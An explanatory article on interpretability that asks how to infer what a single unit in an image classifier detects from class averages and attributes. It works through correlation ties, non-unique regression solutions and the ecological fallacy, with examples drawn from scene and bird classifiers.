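# Inferring what a neural network unit detects from the classes and attributes that accompany its activity

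## What does it mean to say that a unit detects tables?

Unit labelling means describing one small component of a neural network in ordinary words, such as "table" or "snow", based on the inputs that activate it. It belongs to interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies what goes on inside trained networks. One form of unit labelling starts from image categories. A researcher notes which categories activate the component, looks for something they share that the other categories lack, and proposes that as the description.

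The network here is an image classifier, a program that takes in a photograph and outputs a score for each category on a fixed list. In a scene classifier, the categories are places, such as office, kitchen and bathroom. The network computes these scores through layers of simple components called neurons or units. A unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight set during training, then adds up the products. In many networks, a negative total then becomes zero. The result is the unit's activation. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives the example of a unit with the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. For the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, its activation is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606, or about 0.67.

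Many image networks are convolutional, meaning a unit applies the same small set of weights at every position in the picture, so its output is a grid of numbers. Some researchers call the whole grid a channel and use "neuron" for a single position in it, while others call the whole grid a neuron; "unit" covers both. Researchers who want one activation per photograph can take the largest value in the grid or the average.

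Suppose that a unit in a scene classifier activates strongly on photographs of offices and kitchens and weakly on photographs of bathrooms. The unit may detect tables, since offices and kitchens have them and bathrooms generally do not.

Office, kitchen and bathroom are classes, and each photograph as a whole belongs to one of them. Containing a table is an attribute, which photographs from several classes can share. The guess that the unit detects tables goes from classes to an attribute by relying on the statement that kitchens have tables, so it matters whether that statement comes from a class-level attribute or from image-level labels. Someone assigns a class-level attribute once for the whole class, so every kitchen photograph inherits "table: yes". An image-level label records whether a particular photograph contains a table. A photograph of a kitchen without a table would have "yes"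 at the class level and "no" at the image level.

The attributes recorded for a species can differ from those marked in a photograph of it, as a standard collection of bird photographs shows. The collection holds 11,788 photographs of 200 species, and one paid annotator per photograph marked which of 312 attributes were present. Later researchers kept 112 of these attributes and gave every photograph of a species the same values, decided by majority vote within the species. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the votes with the original marks and found that they agreed for about 82% of photograph-attribute pairs. One source of disagreement is that a species' leg colour, for instance, counts as present even in a photograph where the legs are out of view. Annotators also made mistakes, but keeping only the marks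 they were sure of raised the agreement to no more than about 84%.

### Why anyone expected units for objects

A network trained only to name places might contain something that corresponds to furniture, though it need not. The main reason to think it might comes from *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014), which compared two convolutional networks of identical design. One was trained on 2.4 million photographs to name 205 kinds of scene, the other on 1.3 million photographs to name 1,000 kinds of object. The scene network had no labels for the objects in its photographs, but objects do much to define a scene. Antonio Torralba, a senior author, explained in MIT News' *Object recognition for free* that a viewer recognises a bedroom by its bed and a conference room by its table and chairs.

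The team first checked that the scene network's classifications depended on objects. They took photographs that the network classified correctly and removed one segment at a time, always the one whose removal least reduced the score for the correct class, until the network misclassified the image. At that point, the bed remained in 87% of the bedrooms and a bookcase remained in 96% of the bookstores.

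To label each unit, they then collected the 60 images that activated it most strongly, cropped them to the region that activated the unit, and showed them to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. A worker named the common theme in free text, marked the images that did not fit, and placed the theme in one of six groups, ranging from simple colours and lines to objects and whole scenes. Each batch included three images with strongly negative scores, which the worker had to reject before submitting. The unit's precision was the share of images that fitted the theme. The team's tallies of themes included only units with precision above 75%, which excluded a unit that a worker labelled "pool table", at 70%.

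In a later set of slides, *Understand and Leverage the Internal Representations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhou counted 151 object detectors among the 256 units in the last convolutional stage of the scene network, and 59 among 256 for the object network. The 2014 paper implies 141 for the scene network, since it lists 115 units as not detecting objects. By either count, the scene network had more than twice as many object detectors, although it was trained without object labels. Fifteen of its units were matched to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps. The published tally of its objects includes bed, chair and desk, but not plain table.

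Zhou and colleagues also asked why units detected these objects and not others. The number of units for an object correlated at 0.54 with how common the object was in a large set of annotated scenes, and at 0.84 with how often it was the most useful object for telling a scene class from the rest. The second correlation gives the guess that a unit detects tables some initial plausibility, because tables help to separate offices and kitchens from bathrooms. But chairs would help too, and the correlation doesn't show what any particular unit detects.

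The idea that one unit detects one object has since become less secure. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recount that later experiments found a unit's selectivity to be a poor guide to its importance for the task, while others showed that some interpretable units do affect what the network does. Many researchers now suspect that larger networks spread a feature across several neurons, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025). *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) argues that networks probably do not represent human concepts in single units. So it is reasonable to hypothesize that the unit in the scene classifier detects tables, but also that it detects nothing we have a name for.

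### Three claims in one word

Even a researcher who is confident of the label may mean different things by it. "This unit detects tables" can carry any of these claims:

- (a) The activation predicts that a table is present.
- (b) The table in the image causes the activation.
- (c) Later layers use the activation as evidence of a table.

Philosophers and neuroscientists have made similar distinctions between meanings of the word "represents". In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) separate internal states that carry information about something from states that a system actually uses. They accept more than one meaning, since different projects need different ones, but they point out a drawback of the loosest, which requires only that a state carry information. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one carries information about an edge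 in the image, a boundary between two objects and a bit of texture, so by this standard it represents all three at once. By the same standard, the unit in the scene classifier might represent tables, chairs and ceiling lights together.

Prediction, claim (a), comes in degrees, and there is a standard way to put a number on it. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, define the sensitivity of a response *r* to a feature *s* as

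*I(s; r) / H(s)*,

where *H(s)* is the uncertainty about the feature before anyone looks at the response, and *I(s; r)* is the amount by which the response reduces it. Take 100 photographs, 50 of them with a table, and a unit that is active in 45 of the 50 with a table and in 5 of the 50 without. The uncertainty about the table is 1 bit at the start and about 0.47 bits once the activation is known, so the sensitivity is about 0.53. A perfect predictor would score 1.

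How high the number must be before "detects" is a fair word is partly a matter of taste. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, examined a unit in an object classifier for which 59 of the 60 most strongly activating photographs showed monarch butterflies. It would count as a butterfly detector under the 75% rule of Zhou and colleagues. Yet its activation was zero for 72 of the 1,241 monarch photographs in the set. At the threshold that best separated monarchs from everything else, over 99% of the photographs above the threshold showed something else. This is partly because only about one photograph in 580 was a monarch, so even a modest error rate on the others can produce more false alarms than there are monarchs. Still, the top 60 images made the unit look more selective than it was. One moderate standard that Gale and colleagues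 consider is that, at some threshold, hits should outnumber both misses and false alarms.

None of these figures depends on what caused the unit to activate. If the unit actually responded to chairs, and chairs appeared in exactly the 50 of the 100 photographs where it was active, its sensitivity to tables would still be 0.53. Pohl and colleagues illustrate this problem with apples. If the red apples of a variety tend to be ripe and the green ones unripe, a brain response to colour will predict ripeness, and an experimenter who never considers colour will mistake it for a response to ripeness.

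Bird classifiers show that a score can predict an attribute that does little to cause it. Some of these classifiers score named attributes, such as "curved beak", and then use the scores to name the species. In one such model, which Saralajew and colleagues tested, the attribute scores matched the class-level labels about 95% of the time. The researchers then blurred the part of the bird that each attribute describes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores fell by 0.034 on average, only 0.017 more than when the blur covered a random region. The score for a wing attribute therefore predicted that attribute but depended very little on the wing itself. The model probably recognised the species from the rest of the bird, and the species determines the class-level label.

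A second model in the same audit could base each score only on a small patch of the image, and its scores for body, wing and tail attributes came mostly from the head. Unlike the scene classifier's unit, these scores had been trained to match named attributes, which should, if anything, have tied them more closely to those attributes.

A unit can meet (b) without (c). If a unit responds only to tables and its outgoing weights are all zero, tables will activate it, but its activity will not affect the rest of the network. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found something close to this in a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and carries a list of numbers, called a token, for each patch through its layers. They trained the network to count black shapes on an otherwise empty grid. In the final layers, a simple classifier could recover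 the total count from a single shape's token with over 90% accuracy. Only the shapes differed between pictures, so they must have caused the token to carry the count. Yet when Huang and Chang replaced that token with the matching one from a picture with a different number of shapes, the network's answer did not change.

The middle layers showed roughly the reverse. The tokens only weakly indicated the count, but swapping them could change the answer from one to two. The experiment used whole tokens of 768 numbers each, in one small network with artificial pictures, so we can't infer from it how often single units in scene classifiers go unused. It does show that we can't assume a network uses a good predictor without a further test.

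Claim (c) requires more than evidence that the unit influences the output. A scene classifier has no output for "table", so later layers can only use a table unit to raise the scores of scenes that tend to have tables and lower the scores of others. If a researcher disables the unit and the network gets worse at recognising offices and kitchens, the unit matters, but disabling a chair unit could have the same effect. Hu and colleagues call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role. They advise stating what the component supposedly does, then working out what else should change and what should stay the same. If later layers treat the activation as evidence of a table, disabling the unit should also make the network worse at recognising dining rooms and conference rooms, and should affect kitchens with a table in view more than kitchens without one.

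## How does the inference from classes to an attribute work, and when is it valid?

A researcher can turn the guess about tables into a calculation, which also works for a long list of candidate attributes:

1. Run photographs of every class through the network, record the unit's activation for each one, and average the activations within each class.
2. Write a table with one row per class and one column per attribute. Enter 1 if the class has the attribute and 0 if it does not.
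3. Calculate the correlation between the class averages and each column.
4. Propose the attribute with the highest correlation as the unit label.

The averages hide any differences between photographs of the same class, but they are enough to show how the reasoning works.

The usual measure of correlation is Pearson's *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. If *aₖ* is the unit's average activation for class *k*, and *tₖ* is the attribute's entry for that class, then

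*r = Σ(aₖ − ā)(tₖ − t̄) / √[Σ(aₖ − ā)² × Σ(tₖ − t̄)²]*,

where *ā* and *t̄* are the averages over all *K* classes, and each sum runs over the same classes. The top of the fraction is large when the classes with above-average activation are also the ones with the attribute. The bottom rescales the result, so that doubling every activation, for example, leaves *r* unchanged.

Suppose the unit's average activation is 6.0 for offices, 5.0 for kitchens and 0.5 for bathrooms. The mean is 3.83, and the differences from it are 2.17, 1.17 and −3.33. The column for tables is (1, 1, 0), which has a mean of 0.67 and differences of 0.33, 0.33 and −0.67. Multiplying the differences class by class and adding the products gives 3.33. The squared differences sum to 17.17 for the activations and 0.67 for tables, and the square root of the product of these sums is 3.38. So *r* is 3.33 / 3.38, or 0.985.

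### Attributes with the same pattern

A score of 0.985 looks like strong support for tables. But chairs separate the same classes, so their column is (1, 1, 0) too and their score is exactly the same. With three classes and yes/no entries, there are only 2³ = 8 possible columns:

| Office, kitchen, bathroom | Example | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | table, chair | 0.985 |
| 1, 0, 0 | printer | 0.640 |
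| 0, 1, 0 | stove | 0.345 |
| 1, 0, 1 | lack of a stove | −0.345 |
| 0, 1, 1 | sink | −0.640 |
| 0, 0, 1 | bathtub | −0.985 |
| 1, 1, 1 | ceiling | undefined |
| 0, 0, 0 | tree | undefined |

The last two have no score because their entries do not vary, which makes the bottom of the fraction zero.

If a researcher tries 150 attributes on three classes, many of them must tie, because an attribute can be present or absent across three classes in only eight patterns. Eight patterns with 18 attributes each would cover only 144, so at least one pattern must have 19 or more. If the researcher first removes the attributes that all three classes have or all three lack, and 150 still remain, they fall into six patterns, and at least one pattern must have 25 or more.

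The high score is also weaker evidence than it seems. After subtracting their mean, we can draw the three class averages as a single arrow on a flat sheet of paper, and we can do the same for each column of the table. The correlation between the averages and a column is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. The arrows for the six usable patterns are 60 degrees apart, so any other arrow lies within 30 degrees of one of them. If the attribute list includes all six patterns, the best match will therefore score at least 0.866, the cosine of 30 degrees, for any unit whose averages differ at all. For three averages sampled at random from a single normal distribution, the best match would score at least 0.985 about one time in three.

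More classes help with both problems. A cinema has chairs but usually no tables, so adding cinemas to the example changes the column for tables to (1, 1, 0, 0) and the column for chairs to (1, 1, 0, 1). If the unit's average for cinemas is 0.4, tables score 0.990 and chairs 0.560. If the average is 5.5, chairs score 0.987 and tables 0.570. Either result breaks the tie between tables and chairs, but any other attribute that offices and kitchens have and that bathrooms and cinemas lack still ties with tables.

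Class averages can single out an attribute only if no other attribute has the same pattern of presence and absence across the classes. Seven classes allow 128 patterns, so a researcher needs at least eight classes to give each of 150 attributes its own pattern. In practice it would take many more, because some attributes tend to occur together. Most places with a computer keyboard, for example, also have a screen. If every class with one attribute also has the other, adding photographs of those classes will not separate the two.

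The same condition applies to the "method of agreement", which the philosopher John Stuart Mill described in 1843. The method identifies a cause by finding the one circumstance that all instances of an effect share, so it works only if they share just one. Offices and kitchens share many attributes, and comparing them with bathrooms rules out only those that bathrooms also have.

Jayaraman, Sha and Grauman (2014), in *Decorrelating Semantic Visual Attributes by Resisting the Urge to Share*, described the same problem for programs trained to recognise attributes. Their opening example shows three photographs with some attribute and two without it. The attribute could be "brown", "furry", "has ears" or "land-dwelling", and a program that learns any of these will sort the photographs correctly. They also noted that *k* yes/no attributes can combine in up to 2ᵏ ways, and a training set may include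 only a fraction of the plausible combinations.

They tested how much this matters by comparing ordinary attribute classifiers with classifiers whose training discouraged them from using the same image features for unrelated attributes. On one collection of everyday objects, the ordinary classifiers did better on a general sample of familiar classes, with an average precision of 0.377 against 0.302. (Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks images with the attribute above those without it, and 1 is perfect.) They did worse on photographs that broke the usual pattern for their class, such as a cat with its ears out of view, scoring 0.285 against 0.332. This would be expected if they had relied partly on things that usually accompany each attribute. On a collection of birds, though, the other classifiers did better on both kinds of photograph, so some of their advantage may have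 another source.

### Why regression does not solve the problem

Correlation considers one attribute at a time. A natural next step is regression, which fits all the attributes together and estimates how much each adds to the activation when the others stay the same. For tables and chairs, the model is

*activation = b₀ + b₁ × table + b₂ × chair*,

where *b₀*, the intercept, is the activation for a class with neither. With only offices, kitchens and bathrooms, the best fit predicts 5.5 for offices and kitchens and 0.5 for bathrooms. So *b₀* is 0.5 and *b₁ + b₂* is 5, but nothing settles how the 5 divides. Tables could add 5 and chairs nothing, or the reverse, or tables could add 8 while chairs subtract 3.

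This can happen even when every attribute has a different pattern. Take tables (1, 1, 0), printers (1, 0, 0) and stoves (0, 1, 0). The following two sets of coefficients both reproduce the three averages exactly:

- The intercept is 0.5, a table adds 4.5, a printer adds 1.0 and a stove adds nothing.
- The intercept is 0.5, a table adds nothing, a printer adds 5.5 and a stove adds 4.5.

The first solution implies that the unit responds mostly to tables, while the second implies that it ignores them. The three class averages give only three equations for four unknowns (the intercept and three coefficients), so they cannot determine a unique solution. With *K* classes and an intercept, a unique solution is possible for at most *K* − 1 attributes.

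Real collections can easily exceed this limit. *Animals with Attributes 2* (ISTA, 2017) has 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, and a table that gives each kind a value for each of 85 attributes. The values are numerical, so two columns are less likely to match exactly than in a yes/no table. Even so, a regression on all 85 attributes would have 86 unknowns and only 50 distinct rows. More photographs of the same kinds would not help, because every photograph of a kind has the same row.

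Statisticians handle such cases in several ways. One, which *Estimation and Inference with Non-full-rank Models* lists, is to report only the quantities that are the same in every solution. In the example with tables and chairs, that means reporting that a table and a chair together add 5. This is correct about the averages, but it is not a unit label.

Another option is to add a penalty for large coefficients. As *Double Descent* (2024) explains, this typically makes the estimates unique, but they still depend on the data only through the fitted values, which were the same for every solution. The penalty therefore determines which solution is chosen. If it grows with the square of each coefficient, tables and chairs each get a coefficient slightly under 2.5. If it grows with the absolute size, every split of a given total into two positive coefficients has the same penalty, so the tie remains.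 Partial correlation, which measures the association with tables after accounting for chairs, also fails here because no variation in tables is left once chairs are accounted for.

### What else could produce the same averages

Chairs are only one alternative to tables. At least four kinds of explanation fit averages of 6.0, 5.0 and 0.5:

- The unit responds to another attribute that offices and kitchens share, such as chairs.
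- An attribute that they lack reduces its activation. The unit might respond to something nearly every room has, such as walls, and have negative weights for the features of a bathtub.
- It responds to the kind of scene. Offices and kitchens are both rooms for work, and they may have a similar layout or lighting that no object label describes.
- It has two separate triggers, such as monitors in offices and stoves in kitchens.

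The second explanation is why the bathtub scores −0.985. "No bathtub" has the column (1, 1, 0), the same as tables. A researcher who considers only positive correlations with listed objects will never propose "no bathtub".

A well-chosen class can distinguish between some of these explanations. The table below shows what each explanation predicts for three more classes, assuming that cinemas have chairs but no tables, dining rooms have both, and corridors have neither.

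| Explanation | Cinema | Dining room | Corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | low | high | low |
| Chairs | high | high | low |
| No bathtub | high | high | high |
| Rooms for work | low | low | low |
| Monitors or stoves | low | low | low |

The last two explanations make the same predictions for all three classes, so a researcher would need another class to distinguish them, such as a car repair shop with no monitors or stoves. The predictions also assume that each explanation accounts for all of the unit's activity. A unit that responds to tables and, more weakly, to chairs could have an intermediate average for cinemas, and the researcher would then have to decide whether that average counts as low.

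Units with two separate triggers are a particular problem because the procedure assigns each unit only one label. Guo, Anderson and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Interpretation via Fine-Grained Textual Summarization*, found that units in a bird classifier did not always respond to one narrow pattern. They give the example of a unit that responds to both blue heads and black heads. To infer which one triggered the unit, they check other units. If a second unit that responds only to blue heads is active for the same photograph, a blue head is the more likely cause. This may help explain the network's decision about a particular bird, but the first unit still has two triggers.

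Guo and colleagues' method of matching units to attributes shows that ties can also arise with image-level labels. They score an attribute by adding up the unit's activation over all the images that have the attribute, then multiplying the total by a weight that favours more informative phrases. Each image therefore adds the same amount to the total of every attribute it has, even if the activation is strongest at the bird's head and the attribute concerns its feet. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that the true attributes stand out over the whole collection. That is reasonable when other attributes accompany the true one only occasionally. But if two attributes always appear in the same images, their totals are equal, and any difference in their scores comes from the phrase weights, which do not depend on the unit.

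### What the averages can rule out

Class averages are more useful for excluding attributes than for choosing one. Kitchens and bathrooms both have sinks, so if sinks activated the unit, its bathroom average should be high, but it is 0.5. Printers alone would not explain the kitchen average of 5.0, and stoves alone would not explain the office average of 6.0. If 150 attributes were spread evenly over the eight patterns of presence and absence across the three classes, the three averages would reduce the list to about 19, and each further class could at best cut it roughly in half.

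This kind of exclusion rules out an attribute only as the sole trigger. Monitors and stoves are each ruled out in this way, but a unit that responds to both would fit the averages well. The list must also include the right attribute, because otherwise the procedure will still return a best match, but a wrong one. Finally, the attributes recorded for each class must match what its photographs show. If most of the bathroom photographs show only a shower, a low average for bathrooms is poor evidence against sinks.

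### Early work on units and attributes

The early study closest to the example in the table is Ozeki and Okatani's *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks in Terms of Category-level Attributes*. They took a network trained to name 1,000 kinds of object and showed it photographs from the original *Animals with Attributes* collection, which also has 50 animals and 85 attributes, here with yes/no values. For each attribute, they searched the 4,096 units in one of the last layers for the one that best separated photographs of animals with the attribute from the rest. They measured the overlap between the two sets of activations, where 0 means perfect separation and 1 means none. Their search starts with an attribute and looks for a unit, the reverse of the four steps above, and it uses individual photographs instead of averages. But the attributes are still assigned to whole classes, so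 the same ties occur.

The best results were for "plankton" and "skimmer", two attributes related to feeding, each with an overlap of 0.145. A photograph of a whale rarely shows what the whale eats, but Ozeki and Okatani suggest that a unit could predict these attributes by responding to blue or to the ocean, since only animals living in water have them. "Swims" and "water" both had an overlap of 0.366, and a classifier trained on all 4,096 units together predicted each with 85.5% accuracy. Identical scores would be expected if the table lists the same animals for both attributes.

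The unit for "hands" had an overlap of 0.286, and the photographs that activated it most were of primates. In this collection only primates have "hands", so a primate unit and a hand unit would receive the same score. Ozeki and Okatani thought it unlikely that the unit responded to hands.

They were more confident about "stripes", although its overlap was worse, at 0.363. The photographs that most activated the unit showed zebras, tigers, raccoons and skunks, which appear to share no other visible property. This is a good argument, and it depends more on the variety of the animals than on the score. The unit may still respond to any bold dark marking on fur, and Dalmatians, which have spots, would be a useful test of this.

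The study also shows how a class-level table can lead to a false exclusion. "Black" had the worst overlap of all 85 attributes, at 0.774. A colour should be easy for a network to detect, but the table gives "black" to sheep because some sheep are black, so a unit that responded only to black animals would appear to miss most of the sheep. A researcher who trusted the table would conclude that no unit detects black, even though the table may be wrong. The unit for "blue" had the opposite problem, because it was active for photographs of killer whales in blue water, which counted as errors since the table does not list killer whales as blue.

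*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) used a scene classifier's weights to link its units to classes. In this classifier, each unit's average activation feeds directly into the score for every class, so one can rank the units by how much they contribute to a particular class. For "living room", the important units included ones labelled as detectors of sofas, tables and fireplaces. The labels came from the images that activated each unit most. The weights alone would have shown that three units raise the score for living rooms, but not which one, if any, detects tables.

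A larger study of attributes came from Escorcia, Niebles and Ghanem (2015), in *On the Relationship between Visual Attributes and Convolutional Networks*. They also used a network trained to name 1,000 kinds of object, but their attributes were image-level labels: 9,600 photographs, each marked for 25 attributes such as "furry", "metallic", "round" and "brown". For each photograph, they recorded about 660,000 activations from every layer of the network, counting each position in a unit's grid separately and calling it a node. They then used regression to predict each attribute from the activations. For attribute *j*, they chose the list of weights *wⱼ* that minimises

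*Σᵢ (wⱼ · xᵢ − lᵢⱼ)²*, subject to *‖wⱼ‖₁ ≤ μ*,

where *xᵢ* is the list of activations for photograph *i*, and *lᵢⱼ* is 1 if the photograph has the attribute and 0 if it does not. The constraint limits the total absolute size of the weights to *μ*, which forces most of them to zero. Escorcia and colleagues called the nodes with non-zero weights "attribute-centric nodes".

About 1.2% of the nodes were enough to reproduce the labels almost perfectly on the photographs that the researchers had used to choose the weights. With 660,000 weights and 9,600 photographs, such a close fit is easy to achieve. Photographs that the researchers had held back provide better evidence. Given a random photograph with an attribute and another without it, the predictions ranked the first higher 89% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. An earlier method based on hand-designed image features achieved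 80.8% on the 20 attributes for which the researchers had a comparison. So the network's activations carry information about these attributes, although nobody trained the network to recognise them.

Identifying which nodes detect which attributes is harder. There are far more weights than photographs, so without the constraint there would be no unique solution, just as when there are too many attributes and too few classes. When several nodes carry similar information, the constraint tends to keep one and drop the others. A node can therefore be missing from the list for "furry" and still predict fur well on its own.

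The method did not control for correlations between attributes either. Escorcia and colleagues fitted each attribute separately, so the regression for "brown" did not account for whether the animal was also furry. They found that attributes which often appear together, such as "furry", "black" and "brown", tended to have similar weights, while "vegetation" and "violet", which seldom appear together, had dissimilar ones. They took this as a hint that the network efficiently encodes attributes that often appear together as a group. But we would also expect similar weights if some nodes responded only to fur. Many brown things in the photographs are furry, so activity in those nodes would help to predict "brown", and the regression could select them for both attributes.

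The researchers also disabled the selected nodes by setting their activations to zero. Disabling the nodes for all 25 attributes harmed the network's object recognition more than disabling the same number of random nodes in each layer, in some cases by over 20 percentage points. They then disabled the nodes for groups of attributes:

- For "black", "brown" and "furry", the classes that suffered most included indris (a kind of lemur), Chesapeake Bay retrievers and gazelles. Bathtubs were among the least affected.
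- For "gray", "metallic" and "shiny", they included cranes, police vans and pickup trucks.
- For "green", "red", "orange" and "yellow", they included butternut squashes, pomegranates and bananas.

This is evidence that the network uses these nodes and that their effects are somehow related to the attributes. The result for the American chameleon fits less well, because this lizard is often bright green but was among the classes least affected by disabling the nodes for green, red, orange and yellow.

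Because the three attributes in the first group occurred together, the experiment cannot distinguish between fur, brown colouring and being a mammal. Later researchers sometimes described the result more strongly. Haldekar and Ganesan (2017), in *Identifying Spatial Relations in Images using Convolutional Neural Networks*, wrote that the experiments reveal that the network "recognizes" the attributes. Escorcia and colleagues listed correlations between attributes as a subject for future work.

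## Why can class averages mislead about single images?

Even if a researcher had enough classes to show that tables were the only attribute matching the unit's class averages, the unit might not respond to tables. If a unit detects tables, its activation should be higher for a single photograph of a kitchen with a table than for one of a similar kitchen without a table. Class averages describe groups of photographs, and two things can be correlated across groups without being correlated across the individual photographs within them.

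The best-known demonstration comes from sociology. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950) used 1930 US census data on 97 million people aged ten or over. Across the Census Bureau's nine divisions, each a group of states, the correlation between the percentage of residents born abroad and the percentage who were illiterate was −0.619, so divisions with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy. Among individuals, the correlation between being born abroad and being illiterate was +0.118. About 9.9% of immigrants were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of people born in the United States. Anyone who inferred the individual relationship from the division figures alone would have got its direction wrong. Both correlations are correct, and they could both hold if, for example, immigrants tended to settle where the rest of the population was unusually literate.

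In Robinson's other example, the correlations for groups had the right sign but were too large. The correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 for individuals, 0.773 for states and 0.946 for the nine divisions. Robinson argued that merging small areas into larger ones generally raises the correlation. If the same holds for photographs, a few broad classes will tend to produce higher scores than many narrow ones.

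Class averages can mislead about single images because they don't show whether a unit is active for the same images that contain an attribute. Suppose 70 of 100 kitchen images contain tables, and a unit is active for 70 of the 100. The unit could be active for exactly the 70 images with tables, or for all 30 without tables and only 40 with them. In both cases, the class averages are 70% for tables and 70% for activity. *What can ecological studies tell us about death?* explains that epidemiologists call it the ecological fallacy to assume that an association between groups also holds, at the same strength, between individuals.

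### Splitting the correlation in two

Robinson also worked out how the correlations are related. Let *x* be 1 if a photograph has a table and 0 if it does not, and let *y* be the unit's activation. Rearranged slightly, Robinson's equation is

*r_total = η_x η_y r_between + √(1 − η_x²) √(1 − η_y²) r_within*.

The terms are:

- *r_total* is the correlation between *x* and *y* over all the photographs, ignoring their classes.
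- *r_between* is the correlation between the class averages, which here are the share of photographs with a table and the average activation. Larger classes count for more.
- *r_within* is the correlation that remains after subtracting the class average from each photograph's *x* and *y*, so that only differences between photographs of the same class count.
- *η_x* (eta) measures how far the classes differ in how often they have tables. Its square is the share of the variance in *x* that lies between classes. It is 0 if tables are equally common in every class, and 1 if each class has tables in all of its photographs or in none.
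- *η_y* is the same measure for the activation.

Robinson describes *r_within* as an average of the correlations inside each group. The equation is exact for the version defined here, which pools the differences from all the groups.

Suppose we apply the equation to 100 photographs each of offices, kitchens and bathrooms. Tables appear in 90 of the offices, 70 of the kitchens and 5 of the bathrooms. Suppose also that the unit's activation depends only on the class, whether or not the photograph has a table. It is 6.0 for every office, 5.0 for every kitchen and 0.5 for every bathroom.

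The correlation between the class averages is still 0.998. It was 0.985 when each class had only a yes or no for tables. The shares of 90%, 70% and 5% are more accurate, and they raise the correlation because they follow the activations more closely, even though the table label is false.

For the image-level correlation, we need the two etas. Over all 300 photographs, 55% have a table, so the variance of *x* is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. The three classes differ from 55% by 35, 15 and −50 percentage points, and the average of the squared differences is 0.1317. So *η_x* is √(0.1317 / 0.2475), or 0.729. All of the variation in activation lies between classes, so *η_y* is 1. The second term of the equation is therefore zero, and

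*r_total = 0.729 × 1 × 0.998 = 0.73*.

Within each class, whether a photograph has a table doesn't help predict the activation. *r_within* is undefined here because the activation never varies within a class, but it would be zero if the activation had a little random variation unrelated to tables.

The image-level correlation can fall much further than this. *Bats, bugs, and babies*, a critique of an epidemiological study that used county-level data, gives an invented example with four groups. The group averages also correlate at 0.998, but the correlation for individuals is −0.072. According to Robinson's equation, the correlation within the groups must then be negative, which cancels the positive one between them.

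### Why image-level labels are not enough

A correlation of 0.73 is still high for a unit that ignores tables. Even if tables were labeled accurately in all 300 photographs, the unit's average activation would be 5.4 for the 165 photographs with a table and 1.9 for the 135 without. The difference arises because 95 of the 135 photographs without a table show bathrooms. The class is a confound because it affects both how likely a photograph is to contain a table and how strongly the unit activates.

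Similarly, in epidemiology, *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* questions the belief that associations between individuals are inherently closer to the causal truth than associations between groups. Collecting data on individual people avoids mistaking a group correlation for an individual one, but it doesn't remove a confound that affects those people.

The table below compares the unit above with two that do detect tables. One has an activation of 6.8 for every photograph with a table and 0.2 for every photograph without one. The other is the same, but with the two values swapped for a random 13.5% of photographs.

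| | Follows the kind of room | Detects tables | Detects tables, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for offices, kitchens, bathrooms | 6.0, 5.0, 0.5 | 6.1, 4.8, 0.5 | 5.4, 4.5, 1.3 |
| *r_between* | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| *r_total* | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| *r_within* | 0 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Offices with tables minus offices without | 0 | 6.6 | 4.8 |

The class averages barely distinguish the first unit from the second. The image-level correlation distinguishes them, but it is the same for the first and third units, and real units make errors. Only the last two rows distinguish the unit that ignores tables from both units that detect them.

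Robinson concluded that group correlations cannot be used as substitutes for individual ones. The two are equal only if the correlation within groups is at least as high as the overall correlation. Robinson thought this almost never happened with data about people, but it can happen with a unit. For the perfect table detector, the group, within-group and overall correlations are all 1. So the correlation across single photographs may be as high as the class-level correlation, but class averages alone cannot show whether it is.

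### Comparing photographs of the same class

The simplest check is to compare photographs of offices that have tables with photographs of offices that do not. Every photograph shows an office, so being an office cannot explain a difference in activation. If the unit detects tables, its average activation should be clearly higher for the offices that have them. The researcher can then repeat the comparison for kitchens and bathrooms.

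Some classes provide better evidence than others. If activations within a class have a standard deviation of *s*, the difference between *n₁* photographs with a table and *n₀* without has a standard error of

*s √(1/n₁ + 1/n₀)*.

With *s* = 2, this comes to 0.67 for the offices, 0.44 for the kitchens and 0.92 for the bathrooms. The kitchens give the best result because their photographs are the most evenly divided, with 70 in one group and 30 in the other. If every photograph in a class has a table, as might happen with dining rooms, the class provides no comparison.

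To combine the classes, a researcher can weight each class's difference by *n₁n₀ / (n₁ + n₀)*, which gives kitchens about 60% of the total weight, offices 26% and bathrooms 14%. A regression of activation on tables with a separate intercept for each class gives the same combined difference. The separate differences can also help identify what the unit detects. If tables made a large difference in offices and none in kitchens, the unit might respond to desks, or to something that people put on desks.

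Comparing photographs within a class controls only for what all photographs of that class have in common. Offices with tables probably have more chairs than offices without, and a photograph of an office with no table may be a close-up of a bookcase. A difference in the unit's activity within a class is better evidence that it detects tables than a difference between classes, but the unit may instead detect chairs or wide views of a room. Matching photographs on these features, including across classes, can narrow the possibilities further.

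The check also depends heavily on accurate image-level labels. Suppose the annotators mislabel a random 10% of the offices. They mark 9 of the 10 offices without tables correctly, but they also mark 9 of the 90 offices with tables as having none. Half of the offices marked as having no table then have one, and the measured difference for the perfect table detector falls from 6.6 to 3.2. Such random mistakes will not create a difference for a unit that ignores tables, but they can make a real difference hard to detect, especially in a class where nearly every photograph has the attribute.

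### Majority voting in the bird photographs

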